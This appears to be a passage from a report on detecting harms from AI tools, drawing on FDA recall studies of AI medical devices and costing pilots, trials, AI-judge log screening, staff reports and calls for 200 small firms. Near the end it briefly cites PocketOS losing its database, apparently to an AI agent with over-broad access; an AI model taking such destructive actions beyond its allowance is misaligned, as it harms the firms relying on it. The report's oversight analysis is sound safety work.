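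Recalls provide a second record. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

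In that study, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker link. The estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical scanner product was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges around these estimates overlapped widely. The title of another recent paper, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, suggests that few devices have strong evidence.

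Of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied, manufacturers recalled 43, after a median of 458 days. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no report in MAUDE and no safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. Manufacturers may have found some of these faults through private complaints or tests, and some reports may have used a different product name. But a clinic that checked the public databases would have found no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

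Problems with how people used a device had one of the strongest links to recall, although the estimate is imprecise. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such recorded problems. These failures depend on the clinic as much as on the software, which makes pilots and visits more valuable.

Outside medicine, a recent example of detection in routine use came when Claude Code declined in spring 2026 and users' complaints revealed faults that the provider's own tests had not reproduced.

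### The designs side by side

The table combines this record with the evidence on pilots, trials and logs. Its entries are judgements because none of the studies described here compared all six designs on the same AI tool.

| Design | Harms it catches best | Time to detection | Denominator | Work for the small firm | Who usually pays | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised pilot | New kinds of failure, including what staff do with answers | Weeks | Yes, but small | Heavy for a few firms | Provider | Detailed, but conditions are too favourable |
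| Randomised trial | Slow harm to income or health | Months to years | Yes | Moderate: surveys or counts | Researchers or provider | Best for showing cause, poor for rare harm |
| Log screening | Faults visible in text or actions | Days | Yes | Light | Provider | Depends on the judge and the people who check it |
| Voluntary reports | Striking harms that staff link to the tool | Months, or years for many drugs | No | Minutes per report | Whoever runs the scheme | Good for clues, poor for rates |
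| Regular form or call to every firm | Errors that staff noticed but did not blame on the tool | About a quarter | Yes | Under an hour a year | Association or charity | Good if most firms answer |
| Combined weekly counts | Small rises in common errors | Weeks to years | Yes | Little after set-up | Public body or provider | Strong if recording stays consistent |

### A failure once in 10,000 conversations

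To compare the designs, suppose the assistant books the wrong date once in 10,000 conversations, or 200 times a year across the invented group of 200 firms. Suppose also that reading a conversation takes one minute and a call takes ten minutes of two people's time.

| Design | Errors it would find | Average time to three | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot of 20 firms, with every conversation read | 2.4 in 30 working days | 38 working days | 500 hours |
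| Five random conversations a week from each firm | 5 a year | 30 weeks | 500 hours |
| Voluntary reports of 6% of errors | 12 a year | About three months | 15 minutes |
| Quarterly call about all wrong bookings | 40 a year | First round, which brings about ten | 67 hours |
| AI judge that catches 90%, on all logs | 180 a year | About four working days | 11 hours |

The pilot would probably reveal at least one error, but it has a 9% chance of revealing none and only a 43% chance of revealing three. The judge is by far the fastest, but if it wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations, the three real errors are mixed in with about 670 false alarms, and checking them all takes the 11 hours. Reports take almost no time, but about 50 customers get a wrong date during the three-month wait.

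The judge has an advantage only when the error is visible in the log. If the chat says 3 April and the calendar program stores 4 March, a judge that reads only the chat will never find such errors, but the receptionist will find some of them when a patient misses the appointment in March or arrives in April without one.

### A combined plan for 200 firms

Since each design misses something that another can find, the group could combine them as follows:

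1. Before an update, the provider runs the firms' own test cases through the new version.
2. For a major new feature, 20 varied firms take part in a pilot. The provider then switches the feature on for the other firms in random order, a few at a time.
3. Every day, an AI judge screens the logs and the provider's staff read its alarms.
4. Every week, someone at each firm compares five conversations with the appointment book.
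5. Staff report problems to the trade association, on a five-minute form.
6. Every quarter, the association rings each firm and asks about all wrong bookings, refunds and complaints.
7. When three firms have the same fault, the provider switches the function off for firms with that set-up and looks for the cause. A dangerous fault needs only one case.

The table shows illustrative hours per year for the whole group.

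| Part of the plan | All 200 firms | Provider | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases before updates | 200 | 100 | – |
| One pilot a year | 200 | 200 | – |
| Reading the judge's alarms | – | 670 | – |
| Weekly check of five conversations | 830 | – | – |
| Reports | 50 | – | 50 |
| Quarterly calls | 130 | – | 130 |
| Finding causes and sending warnings | – | 150 | 100 |
| Total | 1,410 | 1,120 | 280 |

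Most firms would spend about six hours a year, or seven minutes a week, and the 20 pilot firms would each spend ten hours more. The provider needs roughly two-thirds of a full-time employee. It has to do the screening and testing because only it can see all the conversations and run old versions of the software.

The association's share of the work takes less than a day a week. The association should take the reports and make the calls because owners may speak more freely to their own association than to a company they pay, and it can compare tools from different providers. If a trade has no association, the provider can make the calls, but somebody outside the company should be able to see the results.

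The weekly check would find only about five of the 200 wrong dates, but its purpose is to find common faults that the judge cannot detect. If 1% of bookings were correct in the chat but wrong in the calendar, and every conversation led to a booking, the firms would find about ten such errors in the first week.

### When monitoring costs more than the harm

An owner could reasonably object that the full plan costs more than the errors do. At an illustrative £30 an hour, it costs about £84,000 a year, or £420 per firm, plus computing. If each wrong date costs £50, the failure in the example costs the whole group only £10,000 a year, so the full plan isn't worth paying for if that is the only failure it addresses.

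The reporting scheme is still worth having. Without any monitoring, the fault might last all year. If three reports lead to a repair after three months, they prevent about 150 errors that would have cost £7,500. The scheme costs £3,000 and also covers every other kind of failure.

Reading the judge's alarms is harder to justify. It costs £20,000 a year and prevents about 47 more errors than reports do, which saves £2,300. It would pay for itself if there were about nine such faults a year, or if each error cost around £430. The provider can keep most of the benefit by reading only the alarms on topics where a mistake could be serious, such as gas, medicines or personal data. If these topics make up 1 conversation in 50, the false alarms fall from 160 a day to about three, and reading them takes 13 hours a year instead of 670.

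Firms with low-risk uses could also do the weekly check monthly instead. If all 200 firms did this, the two changes together would reduce the cost to about £230 per firm, and firms would spend an average of about four hours a year of their own time. A florist whose assistant only gives opening hours could skip the checks and just answer the quarterly call.

The comparison also depends on whose losses count. A tenant who misses an appeal because of a charity's chatbot may lose her home, and that loss will not appear in the charity's accounts. Checking also benefits others, because a firm that finds a fault protects the other 199. An owner who considers only her own gains and losses will therefore check too little. The provider could offset this with a discount for firms that take part, as the English unit pays doctors for the longer form.

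The objection is most convincing where a simple safeguard would work better than monitoring. PocketOS could have kept its database by limiting what one token could do, and a fixed emergency message about gas leaks costs almost nothing. A small firm should add such safeguards before it spends hours reading transcripts.
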